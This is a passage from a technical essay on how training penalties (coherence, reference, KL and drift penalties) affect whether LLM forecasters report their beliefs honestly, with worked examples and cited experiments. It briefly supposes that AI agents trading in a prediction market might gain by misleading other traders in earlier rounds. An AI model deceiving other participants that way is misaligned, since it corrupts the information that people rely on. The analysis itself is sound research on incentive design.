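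The average guaranteed profit G over 100 combinations of stock and date was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Since G is a distance, GPT-OSS-120B's answers were on average 0.2 percentage points from a coherent set, while Mistral's were about 20 points away. Even the smaller figure is too large to come from rounding, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

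The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models had training data from after the forecast dates, which weakens this comparison. A model that had memorized the actual returns would be more accurate and more coherent without being better at forecasting.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Asking about two stocks together, with 16 added questions about their joint outcomes, raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.0024 over asking about each stock separately. Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events each. In the "linked" sets, the joint events added up to one of the individual events, while in the "dispersed" sets they belonged to different ones.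 The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, so the number of questions does not explain the whole effect.

Incoherence also varied with the prompt. It rose when the prompt included a headline about the company or instructions to start from past frequencies, but fell when the prompt supplied those frequencies. Notes that should not have affected the forecast could raise incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the requester said they were optimistic about the stock and another in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. A remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70% also had a significant effect.

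Such an anchor could cause incoherence. Suppose the model would give an event 30% and its complement 70%, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%. The answers become 34% and 70%, and the guaranteed profit rises from zero to 0.02. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation, but they found that random variation was not the main cause of incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly.

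Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, but users who ask single questions do not get this benefit. A training penalty would therefore need to compare answers from separate sessions, because answers to the full list would contain little incoherence to correct.

### Consistency and accuracy

In Paleka and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score depended on both the check and the dataset. For the check that compares forecasts of A, B given A, and A and B together, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions that the researchers generated from news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. For all ten checks combined, it was 0.62 on the first set and 0.49 on the second.

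Some of this correlation comes from general ability, since a stronger model may be better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency metric correlated somewhat more strongly, but the comparison included only a few forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues' adjustment experiment tests more directly whether consistency improves accuracy. Their system asks GPT-4o-mini a question and one or more related questions, finds the arbitrageur's preferred answers, and reports the new answer to the original question. Most versions applied this procedure recursively. In the expected-evidence version, each round introduced a new related question. The table gives the results after four rounds on the questions from news articles.

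| Relation used for the adjustment | Violation of that relation, before and after | Average violation over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every adjustment made the forecaster more consistent on the relation it targeted. The negation adjustment worsened the average over all ten checks and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two adjustments improved the Brier score slightly, but Paleka and colleagues concluded that gains in accuracy were not reliable.

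These results are consistent with the arbitrageur's guaranteed improvement, because the guarantee applies to the total score on a set of related questions, while the benchmark scores only the original question. For example, if (0.5, 0.5) replaces (0.6, 0.6) and A wins, the Brier loss on the question about A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the improvement comes entirely from the question about B. An adjustment can therefore lower the total loss on every pair of questions while raising the average loss on the questions in the benchmark.

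Consistency can also improve without any adjustment or penalty. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on about 50,000 forecasting questions that they generated from news articles and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The reward depended only on known outcomes. It was the Brier score for the yes-or-no questions, and correctness combined with a version of the Brier score for the open-ended ones. They then applied the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues to forecasts of events up to 2028. The trained model improved by 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric.

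The difference between 44% and 19% arises partly because, for small inconsistencies, the arbitrage metric grows with the square of the gap, while the frequentist metric grows in proportion to it. If every gap shrank by 19%, the frequentist metric would fall by about 19% and the arbitrage metric by about 34%. The result still shows that consistency can improve somewhat without a consistency penalty. One would expect this if training on outcomes brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, which are coherent.

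### Proposals for a training reward

None of these experiments trained a model on an arbitrage penalty. Andrews proposes adding the linear program's value to a training objective, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using it to reward a whole set of answers. They note that the program calculates this reward exactly, which may make it less noisy than rewards from a separate model trained to assign them.

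In the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a different kind of consistency reward, one that assesses whether the model's reasoning is consistent. They are concerned that a model can earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question despite poor reasoning, because it has only two outcomes to choose from. They also suggest having the model answer further questions related to the main one.

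A reward for consistent reasoning differs from an arbitrage penalty because a model can reason consistently within each answer and still give incoherent forecasts, such as 60% for each of two rival candidates. The reward keeps honesty optimal if an honest forecast can always earn full marks for its reasoning, since it then has the same effect as a penalty that is zero for honest reports. If the grader gives higher marks to confident conclusions, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate. The related questions don't create this problem if they have known outcomes and are scored with a strictly proper rule.

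Like the squared distance to C, an arbitrage penalty cannot replace the score, because a forecaster can avoid it without knowing anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are perfectly coherent, so no arbitrageur can guarantee a profit, although anyone who bets against them will almost certainly make one. Andrews likewise notes that a model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice under uncertainty has well-defined beliefs and goals, but "both could be terrible", so he recommends his penalties only alongside other training signals.

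## A penalty for departing from a reference model's answer

An arbitrage penalty cannot distinguish a good coherent forecast from a bad one. A developer may therefore prefer a *reference penalty*, which grows with the distance between the forecaster's report q and another model's answer r. Yuan and colleagues' training loss includes a term of this kind.

A reference penalty varies across coherent reports, so it violates the constancy condition. With the Brier score and a squared penalty, every forecaster that disagrees with the reference does better by misreporting, however small λ is.

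### The best report

For a single event and the penalty (q − r)², the expected composite loss is

(q − p)² + λ(q − r)² + p(1 − p).

Its derivative, 2(q − p) + 2λ(q − r), is zero only at

q = (p + λr)/(1 + λ).

The best report is thus a weighted average of the belief and the reference. At λ = 0.5, a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 and a reference of 0.6 does best by reporting (0.9 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.8.

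| Report | Added Brier loss | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

Reporting the belief honestly scores no better here than reporting 0.7, which is 20 percentage points away from the belief. In general, the best-scoring report is a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way from the belief to the reference model's answer. That fraction is a third at λ = 0.5 and an eleventh at λ = 0.1.

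Completing the square shows that, apart from a term that does not depend on q, the composite loss is (1 + λ) times the squared distance between q and (w + λr)/(1 + λ). The penalty therefore has the same effect as replacing each outcome with a weighted average of the outcome and the reference. At λ = 0.5 and r = 0.6, an event that happens counts as 0.867 and one that does not counts as 0.2, so even a forecaster who is certain has no reason to report a probability outside that range.

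The logarithmic score gives the same average if the penalty is the KL divergence from r to q. Ignoring a term that doesn't depend on q, the penalty is then the expected logarithmic loss under r, and adding λ times this to the expected loss under p gives (1 + λ) times the expected loss under the blended probability.

### Coherence checks do not detect the distortion

In the two-candidate race, suppose the forecaster believes (0.9, 0.1) and the reference is (0.6, 0.4). At λ = 0.5 the best report is (0.8, 0.2), which is coherent because it sums to one. For any list of events, the best report is coherent if p and r both are, because it lies on the line segment between them and the coherent set C is convex. A coherent report has zero arbitrage penalty, so adding such a penalty to the objective would not correct the distortion.

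Conditional questions are an exception. If a conditional question earns no score when its condition fails, the Brier term applies only if the condition holds, which has probability a, while the reference penalty always applies. A forecaster with conditional belief c then does best by reporting (ac + λr)/(a + λ), where r is the reference's answer. Suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.1 and B given A a probability of 0.9, while the reference gives 0.1 and 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the best reports are 0.1 for A, 0.65 for B given A and 0.08 for both A and B. The product of the first two is 0.065 rather than 0.08, so these reports would fail a consistency check even though the forecaster's beliefs and the reference's answers are each coherent.

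### Two models answering opposite questions

A reference penalty can also look like a coherence penalty. Suppose a developer asks one model for the probability of A, asks another for the probability of not-A, and penalizes sums other than 1. If the answers are q₁ and q₂, the penalty is

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² = (q₁ − (1 − q₂))².

For the first model, 1 − q₂ is a reference answer. If the first model's probability for A is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6, their honest answers are 0.9 for A and 0.4 for not-A, which sum to 1.3. Each model's own probabilities are consistent, but both models incur the penalty because they disagree with each other.

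If the second model's answer is fixed, the first does best at λ = 0.5 by reporting 0.8, as before. If each model instead minimizes its own Brier score plus the penalty, the first reports 0.825 for A and the second reports 0.325 for not-A. As λ grows, both move toward the midpoint of their beliefs, a probability of 0.75 for A.

The same problem can arise with two sessions of one model. If each session runs its own news search, they may find different articles and honestly reach different probabilities. Giving both sessions the same evidence before comparing their answers avoids this.

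### A smaller reward for gathering information

Scoring rules can also encourage a forecaster to find things out, as Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes. A reference penalty weakens this incentive. Substituting the best report into the expected composite loss gives

p(1 − p) + λ(p − r)²/(1 + λ).

Suppose a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 can run a search that will change the belief to 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. Under the Brier score alone, the search lowers the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.15, a gain of 0.09. This is the variance of the belief after the search. A fixed reference adds a cost, because the search also raises the expected squared distance between the belief and r by the same 0.09. The gain is therefore

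0.09 − 0.09λ/(1 + λ) = 0.09/(1 + λ),

or 0.06 at λ = 0.5. A forecaster for whom the search costs 0.07 would run it without the penalty but not with it.

The factor 1/(1 + λ) reduces the gain from searching whatever the value of r, even when the reference equals the forecaster's initial belief and so doesn't distort the report before the search. Multiplying the whole objective by 1 + λ would restore the gain, but the best report after the search would still be distorted.

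Ye and colleagues divide a forecasting agent's shortfall into two parts, matching these two effects. The *information gap* is the difference between what all the available news supports and what the agent's own evidence supports. The *reporting gap* is the difference between what that evidence supports and what the agent states. In the earlier example, the reference penalty creates a reporting gap of 0.01, the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty also reduces the agent's reward for closing the information gap.

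### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often add a related penalty. It compares probability distributions over whole outputs instead of two individual forecasts. If π is the model's distribution over outputs and π₀ is the starting model's, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the optimum. Define a new distribution

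π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(reward(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with its high-reward outputs made more likely. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and credits Korbak and colleagues.

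A forecaster doesn't know the outcome when it writes its answer, so minus the expected loss takes the place of the reward. With the Brier score, the optimal distribution over reports is proportional to

π₀(q) exp(−(q − p)²/β).

Suppose the starting model's answers to a question follow a normal distribution with mean r and variance σ². The product is then also a normal distribution, with mean

(βr + 2σ²p)/(β + 2σ²).

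This is the earlier weighted average with λ = β/(2σ²). If the starting model's answers have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the belief is 0.9, then β = 0.01 gives a mean report of 0.8. Individual reports vary around that mean with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which adds about 0.003 to the expected Brier loss.

The distortion depends on how much the starting model's answers vary, which a developer choosing β may not have considered. With β = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a mean report of 0.7, and one of 0.02 gives about 0.62. GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer exactly in most of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, so its answers may often vary very little.

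Real models choose from a limited set of numbers, and the optimal policy can then change abruptly with β. Suppose the starting model answers 60% in 99 samples out of 100 and 90% in the other, and the belief is 0.9. The optimal policy answers 90% about 99% of the time at β = 0.01, but only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. But this prior is about which text to write, not whether the event will happen. A forecaster that has already used all its evidence has nothing left to update on, so averaging its belief with the starting model's usual answer makes the forecast worse.

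Korbak and colleagues' main argument for the penalty also applies less well to forecasting. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always produces the single highest-reward output, which they call distribution collapse. This is a serious problem for a model that should write varied text, but a strictly proper score should lead a forecaster asked for one probability to always give the same best answer. They acknowledge that only the best output may matter in tasks such as translation, although they still see benefits in keeping a full distribution.

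### Recent forecasters mostly omit the KL penalty

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the KL term because, as noted above, it would make the model trade forecast quality for closeness to the reference. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 resolved questions with each of five strictly proper scores. On 965 other questions, all five versions had lower Brier scores (0.165 to 0.173) than the starting model (0.186). The starting model was also poorly calibrated. Its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.110 on average, compared with 0.043 for the version trained on the logarithmic score. A KL penalty toward the starting model would probably have preserved some of that error, but they did not train a version with one.

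Ye and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero in their own system, but used 0.005 when they reproduced the method of Chandak and colleagues for comparison. The two runs also had different questions, rewards and learning rates, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the KL term. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on new events each day with the negative Brier score. They do not give a KL coefficient in their implementation details.

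Even without the KL term, stopping training early can keep a forecast close to the starting model's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. For example, suppose a forecast starts at 0.6, the target is 0.9, and each step of gradient descent removes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten steps the forecast is about 0.795, almost the same as the 0.8 reached with a reference penalty at λ = 0.5. With more training, the forecast would move closer to 0.9 without the penalty but stay at 0.8 with it.

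### Recovering the belief

A reader who knows λ and r can undo the distortion of a squared penalty by rearranging the formula for the best report:

p = (1 + λ)q − λr.

In the example, the correction gives 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. It assumes that the forecaster reached the optimum, and it multiplies any error in the report by 1 + λ.

Clipping can make it impossible to recover the forecaster's belief from its report. If a system replaces every forecast above 0.95 with 0.95, and the reference is also 0.95, then beliefs of 0.97 and 0.99 both produce a final report of 0.95. Some penalties have a similar effect without clipping. With the penalty λ|q − r| at λ = 0.5, the forecaster moves its report 0.25 toward the reference but never past it. If the reference is 0.6, every belief between 0.35 and 0.85 leads to a report of 0.6.

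With a KL penalty, one can infer the belief p from the change in the distribution of answers, but not from a single answer. At the optimum, the ratio π*(q)/π₀(q) is proportional to exp(−(q − p)²/β), which is largest at q = p. One can therefore look for the answer whose probability grew by the largest factor during training, provided the starting model sometimes gave that answer. Estimating these ratios would take many samples.

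Correcting the report afterward does not restore the forecaster's incentive to gather information. If the penalty made a search unprofitable, the correction recovers only the belief the forecaster held without searching.

### A reference the forecaster has not seen

So far the forecaster has known r. If it has not seen the reference, it must treat the answer as a random quantity R, and its expected penalty is

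E(q − R)² = (q − E[R])² + Var(R).

The best report becomes (p + λE[R])/(1 + λ), where E[R] is the forecaster's expectation of the reference's answer. If E[R] = p, the honest report is optimal. Individual answers can still differ widely from p, as long as the forecaster cannot predict the direction of the difference.

This condition holds if the reference is calibrated and has all the forecaster's information, and possibly more. By the law of total expectation, the forecaster's expected value for the reference's answer is then its own probability. For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5 and two independent clues each point the right way 90% of the time. A forecaster with one favorable clue assigns the event a probability of 0.9. If the reference has both clues, its answer will be about 0.988 if they agree and 0.5 if they conflict. The forecaster assigns a probability of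 0.82 to the clues agreeing, so the reference's expected answer is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If the reference has seen only the second clue, it is still calibrated, but the condition fails. Its answer will be 0.9 with probability 0.82 and 0.1 with probability 0.18, for an average of 0.756. At λ = 0.5 the forecaster then does best by reporting 0.852. A reference that knows less than the forecaster, such as an older model without access to recent news, usually distorts the forecaster's report for the same reason.

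A better-informed reference also reverses the penalty's effect on information gathering. When the forecaster learns something that the reference already knows, its forecast moves closer to the reference's answer on average. The gain from a search is then its value under the Brier score alone multiplied by 1 + λ, rather than divided by it. The search worth 0.09 in the earlier example would be worth 0.135 at λ = 0.5.

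Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove a related result for a score that replaces the outcome entirely with another estimate, which they call a proxy. The squared error against the proxy is strictly proper exactly when the proxy's average equals the true probability. They wanted to score forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes, and they tested the method on 98 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the forecasters' average answer pushed away from 0.5, so that an average of 0.6 became about 0.69. When the number of questions was small, the proxy score predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as the score based on real outcomes.

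*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies this method to language models. It scores each model's forecasts against an aggregate of other models' forecasts, and these scores correlate strongly with scores based on outcomes. That supports using proxy scores to rank models, but does not show that a model trained on them would report honestly.

Witkowski and colleagues expect their proxy to be slightly biased in practice, but argue that a strategic forecaster would need to know the bias to exploit it. This is somewhat reassuring for human forecasters, but less so for a model trained on the penalty, because gradient descent adjusts the model's reports to the bias without any strategic reasoning by the model. Suppose that on a certain type of question the events happen 90% of the time and the reference's average answer is 0.6. Training at λ = 0.5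 will teach the model to report 0.8, even if it never receives the reference's answers as input.

### Comparing scores instead of answers

A developer who wants to know whether a forecaster improves on a reference can subtract the reference's score. The loss becomes

S(q, w) − S(r, w).

The second term does not depend on q, so the honest report remains the unique minimizer under any strictly proper rule, whether or not the forecaster has seen r. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states the same property for proper rules. With the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects to beat the reference by (p − r)². If the forecaster believes 0.9 and the reference is 0.6, the expected advantage is 0.09. The reference penalty would instead add 0.09λ to the forecaster's loss.

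Hanson's *market scoring rule* uses this difference to combine forecasts from many people. Each participant can replace the current forecast and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, where higher scores are better. Someone who repeats the current forecast receives nothing, while someone with a different belief expects a profit from reporting it. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added, so the organizer's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) uses the same payments to study traders who must pay for information. Subtracting the old forecast's score doesn't change the value of searching for information, because that score is the same whether or not the trader searches.

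*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) applies the logarithmic version to AI agents that trade shares in a yes-or-no question. A trader who is risk-neutral and considers only the current round will trade until the price equals its own probability. A trader who plans to trade again might gain by misleading the others first, and a risk-averse trader might stop before the price reaches that probability.

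In reinforcement learning, the subtracted score serves as a baseline. Ye and colleagues, for example, subtract the group average, and in their groups of 16 this multiplies the score's expected gradient by 15/16. The reference model's score could also be a baseline. Subtracting it would show how much the forecaster had improved on the reference, but would not keep the forecaster close to it.

### When a pull toward the reference helps

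A learner with little data may benefit from such a pull. Suppose it estimates an event's frequency from n independent observations, and their average is p̂. Minimizing the average Brier score plus λ(q − r)² gives (p̂ + λr)/(1 + λ), which is the same answer as adding λn imaginary observations whose average is r. The estimate has an expected squared error of

[v + λ²(r − p)²]/(1 + λ)²,

where p is now the true frequency and v = p(1 − p)/n is the variance of p̂. The penalty adds bias but reduces the effect of chance variation in the data.

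If the true frequency is 0.7, the reference is 0.6 and there are 10 observations, a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the expected squared error from 0.021 to about 0.010. With 1,000 observations, the same penalty raises the error from about 0.0002 to 0.0012. At this weight, the penalty reduces the error only with fewer than 105 observations.

The best weight λ is v/(r − p)², which is 2.1 for 10 observations and 0.021 for 1,000. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a developer who keeps λ fixed while collecting more data will eventually pull forecasts too strongly toward the reference model's answer. The formula also requires p, which is unknown, so in practice the developer would have to choose λ by testing forecasts on outcomes held out of the training data.

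## Penalties on constraints that the truth need not satisfy

A coherence penalty keeps honesty optimal because a forecaster with coherent beliefs can report them without being penalized. But the designer has to decide which sets of answers count as coherent. If the designer's condition excludes probabilities that a well-informed forecaster could hold, the penalty is positive at those probabilities and moves the best report away from them. This can happen when the designer requires agreement between wordings that carry different evidence or between forecasts made on different dates, or is wrong about how two events are related.

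Most such conditions are linear: a weighted sum of the answers, Σaᵢqᵢ, must equal some number b. Let v be the amount by which the forecaster's beliefs miss that target. If the loss is the Brier score plus λ(Σaᵢqᵢ − b)², setting its derivative to zero gives

qᵢ = pᵢ − λaᵢu,

where u is the amount by which the report itself misses the target. Multiplying by aᵢ and adding up gives u = v − λuΣaᵢ², so

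u = v/(1 + λΣaᵢ²).

If v is zero, the best report is the belief at any weight. If v is anything else, every positive λ distorts the report.

### Agreement across wordings

Suppose a forecaster is asked "Will the embattled minister resign by June?" in one session and "Will the minister resign by June?" in another. A designer treats the questions as paraphrases and adds the penalty (q₁ − q₂)² with weight λ. But journalists mostly write "embattled" about ministers in trouble, so the word is evidence. If 70% of ministers in the first kind of question resign and 30% in the second, the honest answers are 0.7 and 0.3. The weights aᵢ are 1 and −1, so the penalty shrinks the gap between the optimal answers by a factor of 1 + 2λ. At λ = 0.5, the optimal answers are 0.6 and 0.4.

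Whether this makes the forecasts worse depends on where the questions come from. If an editor adds or deletes "embattled" at random, the word no longer predicts resignation. With equal numbers of both kinds of minister, half resign under either wording. The table gives the expected Brier loss per question.

| Answers to the two wordings | Writers choose the word for a reason | An editor adds it at random |
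|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score alone favors the right pair of answers in each case, provided that the training questions arise in the same way as users' questions. The penalty favors equal answers in both cases. A designer who expects the wording to be uninformative can instead randomize the wording of the training questions and score every version. The honest answers are then equal, so they incur no penalty.

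Language models are first trained on text rather than outcomes, and that training can keep rewarding different answers in different styles. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint without outside peer review, proves this for a corpus by two authors who write equally often. The first always asserts a certain statement, and the second always denies it. Each author uses their own characteristic style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the other's style the rest of the time, so ρ measures how strongly style indicates the author. The training objective is the logarithmic score on the text, and only the true conditional distribution minimizes it. By Bayes' rule, a text in the first author's style comes from that author with probability (1 + ρ)/2. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly therefore gives the statement a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style and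 (1 − ρ)/2 in the second's. At ρ = 0.4, these are 0.7 and 0.3.

An arbitrageur can sell one unit of the statement at 0.7, buy one at 0.3 and keep 0.4 whether the statement is true or false. Dragonevskiy gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, counting one unit sold and one bought. The definition of G caps trading at one unit in total, which halves the profit. More data or a larger model would not remove the profit, because the model is already at the optimum of its objective.

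Such a model has arguably made no mistake, because style is evidence about the author and ignoring it would make the model worse at predicting the text. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that the model is now used for a different task. A user who asks whether the statement is true chooses the style or language freely, and that choice is not evidence about the fact. The demand for agreement therefore covers only wordings that the developer has declared equivalent. Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training term that compares answers across wordings can remove the disagreement between them.

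That conclusion is right for a model trained only on the corpus. But if the model were asked about known facts in a randomly chosen style, a strictly proper score would also be lowest when the answers agree. Agreement doesn't make the answer correct. With a very large λ, both answers in the example approach 0.5, which is only the share of authors who assert the statement. A user's phrasing is also sometimes relevant. The phone battery level in Andrews and Sarkar's prompts reveals nothing about a stock, but a question about when "the strike at the Leipzig plant" will end reveals that there is a strike.

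Andrews would compare paraphrases only within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because he doubts that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. The two-author corpus suggests one reason they might differ. A role assigned in the prompt may work like a style, leading the model to predict what a person in that role would write.

Forcing two wordings to agree can appear to do harm even when they must have the same answer. Dragonevskiy moved a small model's answers to the nearest coherent ones without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases. The test had only 412 statements, so the fall may be due to chance. Accuracy can also fall while the Brier score improves. Suppose a statement is true and its two wordings get probabilities of 0.55 and 0.2, so only the first is on the right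 side of 50%. Replacing both with their average, 0.375, puts both below 50%, yet the total Brier loss falls from about 0.84 to 0.78.

### Stability across dates

A rational forecaster that expects to believe 0.6 tomorrow should already believe 0.6 today. In general, E[p₂] = p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities on the first and second dates and the expectation uses everything it knows on the first date. Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*, and it follows from the law of total expectation.

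The property concerns the average update, and individual updates can be large. Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance before a televised debate, and the debate is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 10%. The average is still 50%, but the forecast is certain to move by 40 points. A penalty on (q₂ − q₁)² with weight λ pulls the second report toward the first, so the best second report is (p₂ + λp₁)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, a forecaster whose belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9 reports 0.7. The first report stays honest even if the forecaster plans ahead, because the expected update is zero.

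Suppose the designer applies the same penalty on later dates, no more news arrives, and the forecaster minimizes each date's loss separately. Its next two reports are 0.8 and 0.85. Anyone who knows about the penalty can predict these increases, so the reports lack the martingale property that the beliefs had, even though the penalty was meant to make the forecasts consistent over time.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove a result that explains what the penalty discourages. On average, a rational forecaster's squared movement equals the reduction in its uncertainty. For a single event, measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), the expected Brier loss of an honest report. Because E[p₂] = p₁,

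E(p₂ − p₁)² = E[p₂²] − p₁² = p₁(1 − p₁) − E[p₂(1 − p₂)].

In the debate example, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the squared movement is 0.4² = 0.16. As *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) notes, the equality holds whatever process generates the evidence. Penalizing movement therefore penalizes learning, because a forecaster that starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the outcome accumulates 0.25 of squared movement on average, whether it learns everything at once or in a hundred small steps.

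The best case for a movement penalty is that some of a real model's movement is noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares movement with uncertainty reduction in language-model agents, and adjusts for the 2σ² that an independent error with variance σ² in each stated belief adds to the expected movement per step. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds 0.005 per step. Over 30 days without news, it would add 0.15, almost as much movement as the debate causes. A penalty on movement would reduce this noise, but it would also reduce the response to the debate.

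Penalizing the average drift avoids most of this distortion. The designer averages the updates over n questions and squares the average, rather than squaring each update. The expected square of an average of n independent honest updates is 1/n of the expected square of one update. If the model answers each question separately, the penalty then has the same effect as a movement penalty with weight λ/n. With λ = 1 and 100 questions, the best report after a favorable debate is about 0.896 instead of 0.7. The questions have to be independent, because updates on questions that all depend on the same debate will move together, and averaging them will help little.

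A simple average can also miss predictable updates that cancel. Suppose a forecaster always moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.1. The two updates average to zero, but each is predictable from the prior belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) detects this pattern by fitting a line that predicts the update from the prior belief. The score is the slope of that line, which is 1/3 in this example. For a rational forecaster, the expected score is zero, however large the individual updates are.

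He and colleagues applied the score to six language models as they reasoned step by step, with another model judging how confident the text sounded at each stage. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so the reasoning tended to strengthen whatever view the model started with. Random error in the measured starting belief would lower the slope, because an overstated belief tends to be followed by an apparent fall. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for questions about values. At 0.037, the expected updates from beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by only about 2 percentage points per step, although the effect can accumulate. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. The researchers propose using the score as a training objective but did not test this.

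Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models with a penalty on average drift. Their models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the prompt for the next, so the later evidence was the model's own answers rather than new information. In this setting, the martingale property requires the model's probabilities for the next answer to equal its probabilities several answers later, averaged over the possible continuations. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

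Kim and colleagues measured the drift as the expected distance between the model's immediate prediction and its average prediction several answers ahead. Their training loss used the same kind of comparison. They sampled several continuations, averaged the model's predictions at an earlier and a later step up to six answers ahead, and trained the earlier average to match the later one. A single sampled answer could still change the next prediction a great deal, as long as such changes canceled out across continuations. Averages over a limited number of continuations are noisy, so they sometimes corrected for the resulting bias.

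Training reduced the drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three benchmarks. The next table shows how the quality of Llama's predictions changed when the prompt also contained five independently sampled answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% → 62.2% | 0.128 → 0.157 | 0.509 → 0.512 |
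| AI2-ARC | 80.7% → 80.5% | 0.126 → 0.085 | 0.328 → 0.287 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% → 77.0% | 0.197 → 0.067 | 0.432 → 0.330 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the other two measures improved on two benchmarks and worsened slightly on the third. The benchmarks had only 100 to 200 questions each. Kim and colleagues also averaged a long run of answers for the untrained model but used the trained model's first prediction, so the comparison reflects a change of method as well as the training. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but does not ensure good calibration. Their training loss did not use the correct answers, and a model that always answers "A" with certainty would have no drift.

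These experiments do not show how a model trained this way would respond to real news. A designer could handle news by applying Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check before the debate, conditioning on whether A performs well. This tests the martingale property for a single future event, and a penalty on violations would not punish an honest forecaster for moving from 0.5 to 0.9 the next day.

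### Relations between events that do not hold

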